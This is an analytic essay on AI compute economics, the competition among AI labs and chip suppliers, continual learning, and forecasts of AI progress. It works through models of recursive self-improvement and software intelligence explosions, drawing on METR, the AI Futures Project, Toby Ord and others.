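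Under the break-even rule, a lab that uses 40 percent of its chips for inference can pay, on average, at most 40 percent of what each inference megawatt earns. If each earns $50 million, the limit is $20 million per megawatt. Dylan Patel suggests that labs earning $100 million could pay $50 million, but the rule limits their average cost to $40 million. They could pay more for some chips if older contracts kept the average down, or if they used a larger share of their chips to serve customers.

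He instead expects labs to give a smaller share of their compute to customers and a larger share to research. Dwarkesh Patel asked what investors would think of that. If a lab had 20 gigawatts and could earn $100 billion a year from each, moving 10 percent of its compute from inference to training would cost it $200 billion a year in sales. At an inference share of 30 percent, the break-even revenue in the table would rise from $32.5 million to about $43 million. A lab can put research ahead of sales only if its prices stay high or investors keep funding it.

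There are other limits. Google, Meta and Amazon may not want to sell so much of their capacity. Labs that delay their best models for safety reasons earn less from each chip. SemiAnalysis projects $11 trillion of capital spending between 2024 and 2029, about $5 trillion of it borrowed, which Dylan Patel thinks would raise interest rates. He also expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027, since cloud companies usually have to sign up a customer before they can borrow to build.

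The forecast that the two leaders will increase their share is convincing, but for them to take nearly everything, revenue per megawatt would have to keep rising faster than the price of compute. Dwarkesh Patel objected in the interview that in a competitive market, the price of compute should rise until it is close to what the best user can earn from it. Chip owners would then collect much of the money, followed by Nvidia and the memory makers as they raised their own prices. The two labs could therefore run most of the world's AI compute and keep only a modest part of the profit.

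### What cheaper chips would change

Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75 percent for the financial year that ended in January 2025. At that margin, a chip that sells for $100 costs $25 to make. If competition cut the margin to 50 percent, the price would fall to $50.

The cost of computing would fall by less than Nvidia's prices, because a data centre also needs buildings, power and networking. Suppose Nvidia's products make up 60 percent of the total cost. Halving their price would cut the total by 30 percent, so the same budget would buy 43 percent more compute. Even if Nvidia sold at cost, the budget would buy only 82 percent more. The largest training runs grew by that much in about four and a half months when they were growing fivefold a year. Competition among chip suppliers could therefore bring a useful one-time saving.

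A lower margin does not by itself produce more chips. While memory is scarce, a price cut by Nvidia would mostly shift profit to the companies that sell memory or rent out the finished machines. Supply grows only if a new chip uses manufacturing capacity that would otherwise go to something else, or does more work with the same memory.

When supply can expand, cheaper chips increase every buyer's compute by the same percentage. A company with $10 billion and a start-up with $100 million would each get 43 percent more compute, so the company would still have 100 times as much as the start-up. The start-up's position improves only if the extra compute takes it past some threshold, such as having enough to train a useful model for one industry.

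So far, the main alternatives to Nvidia have gone largely to the leaders:

- **Google:** The Information's *AMD Revenue Jumps 38%, Anthropic’s $200B Google Deal* (2026) put the value of Anthropic's agreement with Google at $200 billion. Dylan Patel says Anthropic is also buying Google's TPU chips to install outside Google's own cloud.
- **Amazon:** In 2025 Amazon opened a cluster of nearly half a million of its Trainium2 chips for Anthropic.
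- **AMD:** In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to use six gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as the project progressed. That works much like a discount for a very large customer.

These deals suggest that competition among suppliers has expanded the leading AI companies' chip fleets more than it has widened access. A small company can't get such terms because it can't commit to gigawatts of capacity. It is also less free to switch chips. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, DeepSeek designed its model's sub-networks around an earlier generation of Nvidia chips, and the model runs poorly on Google's TPUs. A start-up that depends on DeepSeek's open weights therefore gains little from cheap TPUs.

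Nvidia has a reason to resist concentration among its customers, because a supplier has less bargaining power with two enormous customers than with hundreds. The same Sequoia page describes Nvidia as financing smaller cloud companies to keep the market divided. If that financing continues, it may do more to spread access than price cuts by Nvidia's competitors.

### Three markets for models

Competition among developers would look very different depending on what gives a developer its lead.

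| | Scale decides | Learning from customers decides | Methods spread quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of a lead | The largest budget for training and research | The most useful experience from deployment | A new idea, until others copy it |
| Main use of extra compute | Training and experiments | Inference that also provides training data | Serving customers cheaply |
| Who keeps most of the profit | A few labs, or the chip owners they depend on | Labs with many loyal customers | Customers and chip owners |
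| Main threat to the leader | A richer rival | Customers who keep their data | Almost any competent follower |

If progress depends mainly on scale, the largest developer has an advantage because it can spread its fixed cost over more use. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that even inefficient training can be worth the money when a developer spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A $5 billion model costs 50 cents a session over 10 billion sessions and $5 a session over 1 billion. But Second Thoughts wrote in mid-2026 that only five companies had been able to spend billions on a leading model, and that three of them, Meta, xAI and Google, were not getting results to match. Google had plenty of chips, data, money and skilled researchers, yet fewer than one percent of respondents to an informal survey preferred its Gemini model for coding.

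If methods spread quickly, customers get good models cheaply, but developers have more trouble paying for the next model. In the earlier example, sales of $25 billion a year recover $5 billion over a four-month lead but only $2.5 billion over a two-month lead. Developers would have to spend less, keep their methods secret, or find a source of income that does not depend on having the best model. Progress at the frontier might slow even while access to AI improved.

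The 2026 market combines the first and third columns. Two companies are far ahead in compute and revenue, and followers with much less compute remain a few months behind. The middle column is mostly a prediction, because frontier models do not yet update their parameters as they work.

### Whether continual learning would produce a single winner

The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* argues that continual learning would favour whoever is ahead. The best model would attract the most users and the most difficult work, learn from that work, and improve, which would attract more users. Switching would also become harder for customers, because they would be replacing an assistant that has months of experience with their company with one that has none. Today, by contrast, a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code.

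Labs might pay for this experience by giving discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions. They might withhold their best models from companies that don't. They would also have a strong reason to release models early, because a model held back for four months would miss four months of learning.

Patel's December 2025 essay takes nearly the opposite view. He expected continual learning to arrive gradually, so that when one lab made some progress, the others would see how the feature behaved and copy it. He also expected each additional copy of a model to learn less than the one before.

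Whether a leader pulls further ahead depends on how strongly its extra experience attracts new users. In a simple model, a leader with R times its rival's accumulated experience attracts R^g times as many new users. If g is 0.5, a leader with four times the experience attracts only twice as many new users, so its advantage shrinks. If g is 1.5, it attracts eight times as many, and its advantage grows until the rival has almost no users. The value of g depends on how much extra experience improves a model and how readily customers move to a better one, and both effects must be strong for a single winner to emerge.

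The first effect probably weakens with scale. If learning from deployment followed the same curve as training text in the published Chinchilla formula, halving the remaining errors would take about 12 times as much experience. A thousand AI consultants might learn most of what consulting jobs have in common, and the millionth would add very little. A rival with half the leader's experience would then be behind only by the time it takes to double its own, or about three and a half months if both companies' experience grew tenfold a year.

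Switching costs weaken the second effect because they keep every supplier's customers from leaving, not only the leader's. A law firm that has spent a year training its assistant will not drop it for a competitor's slightly better model. This suggests a market of several suppliers with loyal customers and high margins, as in cloud computing. Amodei made that comparison when Patel asked how labs would make money.

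There is also little past evidence for a runaway loop. Patel notes that earlier supposed feedback loops, from chat users and from synthetic data, did little to reduce competition. Second Thoughts describes OpenAI as mostly unchallenged for three years after ChatGPT appeared, yet by early 2026 insiders broadly agreed that Anthropic had overtaken it in the areas that mattered. This is only moderately good evidence, because those models learned from users slowly, when developers retrained them. According to Gradient Flow, American labs already benefit from a loop in which serious users expose failures that the labs use to improve the next model.

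**Data portability** would greatly weaken the loop. Suppose a company keeps 10 billion tokens of records of its assistant's work. Training a new model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all of them would take about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or some 2,000 hours on one H100 chip at the efficiency assumed earlier. At $3 an hour, that is about $6,000, so portability would depend mainly on whether the customer owns the records and may use them to train a competitor's model. The records may also leave out something the old model had learned, and a supplier that controls the only copy of its updated parameters has little reason to help.

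A customer's refusal to let a lab learn from its work matters most when that experience is most valuable. Dylan Patel says the trading firm Jane Street, which sponsors the podcast, earns far more from the tokens it buys than Anthropic earns in profit from selling them. Such a firm would be foolish to let a shared model learn its trading methods, because its rivals could then use them. A lab could threaten to withhold its best model from customers that refuse, but the threat is limited while open-weight models are about four months behind. It would be much more serious if the gap grew to two years.

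**Specialisation** would divide the market further. A model that learns from hospitals would diverge from one that learns from software companies, and the leader in one field might not lead in the other. But the cost of running such models favours large customers. A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory whether it writes one answer or thousands, so it works efficiently only when many requests share the same parameters. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to run efficiently, according to the podcast. A large company could keep its own fully updated model busy, while a single user might pay over 100 times as much for each token. Small additions to a shared model, such as those made with the LoRA method described earlier, would reduce this problem if they could hold enough of what a user's assistant learns.

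Distillation would help rivals copy general skills that a leader's model had learned from customers, since those skills would show in the model's answers. It would work less well for knowledge found only in one customer's copy of the model, but that knowledge is also of little use to anyone else.

These points make it unlikely that continual learning will produce a single winner, unless one lab solves the problem suddenly and keeps its method secret for a long time. A few large suppliers, each strong with different customers, seem more probable. That market could still be very concentrated, with higher prices than today's.

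Dylan Patel's argument for concentration relies on a different loop. He expects labs to find compute so valuable for their own research that they sell less and less of it. But compute used for private experiments can't serve customers, so a lab that tried to win through research would leave some customers to its rivals and give up some of the experience that the customer loop requires.

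## What each view implies for forecasts

Forecasters who agree on how fast AI has improved can still disagree about next year because they attribute the improvement to different causes. Those who credit larger training runs expect progress to slow when chips run short, while those who credit better methods expect a smaller slowdown. Those who think AI systems will soon take over AI research expect progress to speed up sharply.

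### A simple model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model, has been rising by about 15 points a year. Suppose that training compute has grown fivefold a year and that software progress has added a factor of three, so that effective compute has grown 15-fold. If every tenfold gain in effective compute adds the same number of points, that number is 15 / log₁₀ 15, or about 12.8, and

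points per year = 12.8 × log₁₀(compute growth × software growth)

The chip forecasts described earlier suggest that compute growth will eventually fall to around twofold a year. The table shows what would follow.

| Case | Compute growth | Software growth | Effective compute growth | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent past | 5× | 3× | 15× | 15 |
| Compute slows | 2× | 3× | 6× | 10 |
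| Both slow | 2× | 2× | 4× | 8 |
| Software makes up the difference | 2× | 7.5× | 15× | 15 |
| Software speeds up | 5× | 20× | 100× | 26 |

The disputed estimates of software progress change this forecast only slightly. If software has improved sixfold a year, effective compute has grown 30-fold a year, and each tenfold gain has added about 10 points. Slowing compute growth to twofold a year would then leave gains of 11 points a year, compared with 10 under the lower estimate of software progress.

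The fivefold figure for compute matters more. It describes growth in the largest training runs, but training compute for most of the best models grew by at most 1.6-fold a year in the two and a half years after GPT-4. If progress depended on the compute used to train those models, twofold annual growth would not be a slowdown.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds its model on the same assumption. In the group's August report, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the leading ECI score at 161 and assumed that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points. They also warned that it is getting harder to treat training compute as a single number that determines capability.

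The model treats compute and software as independent. If many innovations save more compute in larger runs, as some of the evidence suggests, slower growth in training runs would also slow software progress. The "both slow" row shows software progress dropping from threefold to twofold, which is about the drop Forethought's estimate implies if training runs stopped growing. If they only grew more slowly, the drop should be smaller.

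A breakthrough in continual learning would make the formula unreliable, because a system could improve without a new training run. If a released model gained one point a month from its work, the formula would leave out 12 points of improvement a year. The ECI might not record the gain either, since it normally scores a model as its developer supplies it, without anything the model later learns on the job. It would also leave out most of what a team of agents adds to a single model.

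### The measured trend

Epoch AI's data on the best models up to 1 September 2026 show growth of about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is close to the 15 points assumed above, with no sign yet of the slowdown or an explosion.

Progress may look faster when unreleased models are included. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, which had given it unusually deep access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems). METR estimated that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz thinks one could still argue from public models alone that progress jumped once,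 with the release of Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but Anthropic's internal models make that much harder to argue.

If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, a doubling means 30. The comparison is fair only if METR also dated the older models from when Anthropic first had them, rather than from their public release. Otherwise the recent line would look too steep.

### Ord and Patel: slower or more gradual progress

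Toby Ord said in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He based this on the analysis of reinforcement learning (RL) described earlier. In his view, the RL gains that take little compute were nearly used up, and growth in pretraining had already stalled.

This is a good argument for the second row of the table, but it includes little about software. If compute doubled each year, software would have to improve 7.5-fold a year to keep the ECI rising by 15 points a year. That is above the lower estimates of past progress but below Ho's guess of tenfold for the whole of training. Steady growth through September 2026 doesn't count against Ord's forecast, since he did not expect a slowdown until 2027. METR's result is harder to reconcile with his forecast, and he does not appear to have published a revised one since the result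 came out.

Dwarkesh Patel's forecast depends on learning on the job. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, and that by 2032 one could learn a job's details and preferences as well as a person does. He had several reasons for thinking this would take years. An agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, so each rollout takes a lot of compute. Developers had no store of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet. And even simple ideas take a long time to get working. o1 came two years after GPT-4, although the idea behind it was simply to train the model on problems with checkable answers.

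Patel also expects continual learning to arrive gradually, so the trend would bend upwards without a sudden jump. His 2032 date is now old, however, and Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists him among the people who reconsidered their timelines after METR's report.

### The AI Futures Project: an AI researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast most. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

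The August update explains a simple version of the calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers at leading companies work twice as fast, an uplift of 2. He guessed that (uplift − 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months

and gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, roughly what Anthropic's staff surveys imply, the answer would be November 2027. The forecast is very sensitive to an input that nobody has measured well.

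*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's own median for the AI researcher had been around 2030.

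METR's report was the main reason for the change. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They then extrapolated in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
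| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the evidence behind it comes from one company over about a year, and some of it is that company's staff rating their own productivity. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November. That surprise is a reason to distrust the old model but also, to some extent, the new measurement, especially since METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may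 contain errors. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid progress, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent.

### Why software might be enough

Automated AI research is the hardest case for forecasts based on chip supply, because it could speed up software progress without more chips. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Sam Altman said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", but it also notes that people still choose the research goals and check the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI already speeds up the company's work, but that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

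The argument for a software-only explosion has a standard mathematical form, which Ord sets out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β is positive if ideas get harder to find as software improves. With human researchers, progress can continue at a steady percentage rate only if their number keeps growing.

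Once AI systems can do all the research, the labour supply is L = C × A, where C is the compute available to run them and A is the efficiency of their software. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If C stays fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so each improvement makes the next one come faster if λ is larger than β, and growth slows if λ is smaller.

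What matters is therefore the ratio r = λ/β, and whether it exceeds 1. As Davidson explains, researchers usually estimate it from history:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If software efficiency and research inputs have both grown threefold a year, r is exactly 1. If software efficiency has instead grown tenfold a year with the same growth in inputs, r is log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1. The disputed rate of past software progress made little difference to the simple model, but in this one it determines whether there is an explosion.

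Scale-dependent innovations would lower r, because past gains came partly from growing training runs. In Davidson's invented example, described earlier, a company measures a 3.3-fold software gain that would have been 2.5-fold with compute held constant, which lowers r by about a quarter. He considers the effect small in practice, but if r had appeared to be 1.2, a cut of a quarter would lower it to 0.9, below the threshold.

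### Whether experiments need more chips

A million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and if a laboratory has chips for only a limited number of experiments, extra researchers may spend their time waiting. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes such hardware limits as sceptics' most common objection.

The question is how easily research labour can replace experimental compute. Economists often describe this with a function such as

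R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is total research effort, L is labour and E is compute for experiments. Start with both at 1 and multiply the labour by 100. If ρ is 0.5, the two replace each other fairly well and research effort rises 30-fold. If ρ is −1, they do not, and effort less than doubles however many researchers the company adds.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by fitting two versions of such a function to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu also worked on, calls the results inconclusive.

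People who expect an explosion reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that AI with good research taste would run fewer wasted experiments. Both points seem right for small experiments. They help less with a method whose value shows only in a very large run, which researchers would still have to do unless they could reliably extrapolate from smaller ones. METR apparently found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis, so outsiders cannot check it.

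### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know the whole research function. They ask how strongly a gain in capability feeds back into further gains, and break the loop into three parts:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in capability from better software) > 1

If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating even if staff and chips don't grow. The return to research, r, is estimated from history as before. The middle term is the least certain, and it covers the period when people still do part of the work.

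One ECI point takes about 20 percent more effective compute, and with chips fixed, software has to supply all of it. In the simple model with r equal to 1, research productivity must therefore rise by about 20 percent with each point, or the next point will take longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues put this threshold at 15 percent, using their own estimates. From what engineers report about their own speed, they calculate that productivity has actually risen by around 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. That is about 60 percent of their threshold, though they think the feedback loop has been getting stronger.

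Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he uses the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He reads the laboratories' data as showing sharply diminishing returns. Benchmark scores rise quickly while performance on OpenAI's real research tasks barely improves, and companies need exponentially more resources to maintain the same pace. Better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown.

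The gap between these two estimates is easier to judge over a year. At 9 percent a point, 15 points would make research 3.6 times as productive. Naam's conclusion, set against the same 15 percent threshold, implies a gain of only 1.5 to 3 percent a point, or roughly 25 to 55 percent over the year. (The threshold itself would require about an eightfold gain.)

METR's later report allows a rough check. In the simple model, AI can speed up overall progress 1.7-fold without extra compute only if software efficiency grows 20-fold a year, about 2.7 times its usual pace on a log scale. Research would have to be at least 2.7 times as productive as before, which is much closer to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate than to Naam's. But at the bottom of METR's range, where the total acceleration is 1.3-fold and AI causes 80 percent of it, the same calculation gives only 1.6 times, almost within Naam's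 range. Naam's September figure looks too low on METR's central estimate, but METR's uncertainty is too wide to rule it out.

The 9 percent figure is also questionable because it relies on engineers' reports, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill, who both work at METR, call the paper's calibration "very loose" in a METR note (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

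Fast progress would not by itself prove that the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When it is above 1, improvements build on one another from one development cycle to the next. A company could double its pace by hiring well while its number stays below 1, or its number could pass 1 some time before anyone notices an acceleration. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with a number above or below 1.

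### How far an explosion could go

An acceleration could be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even infinite improvement in that process could at most double total efficiency. Some gains also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

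The acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might become extremely good at work that a computer can check, such as optimising code, and improve far more slowly at law or management. RL also favours checkable work, because it works best where rewards are quick and exact. A company could then have superhuman AI researchers and still lack the experience needed to train its models for most other jobs. AI systems that could learn those jobs by doing them would remove much of this limit.

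Ord adds a limit that most models leave out, which he calls generation time. This is the time between one AI and the better AI it helps to build. In the equation above, capability can reach infinity on a particular date, but Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. It probably cannot, because training runs and experiments take time. The AI Futures Project made a related change in August, when it included the time needed to train a new model in its simulations and found very fast takeoffs less likely.

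Progress can still accelerate even if the time between generations stays the same. Suppose each generation takes three months, the first adds 4 ECI points, and each later one adds twice as much as the one before. After a year the total gain is 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 60 points, which would take four years at the recent rate.
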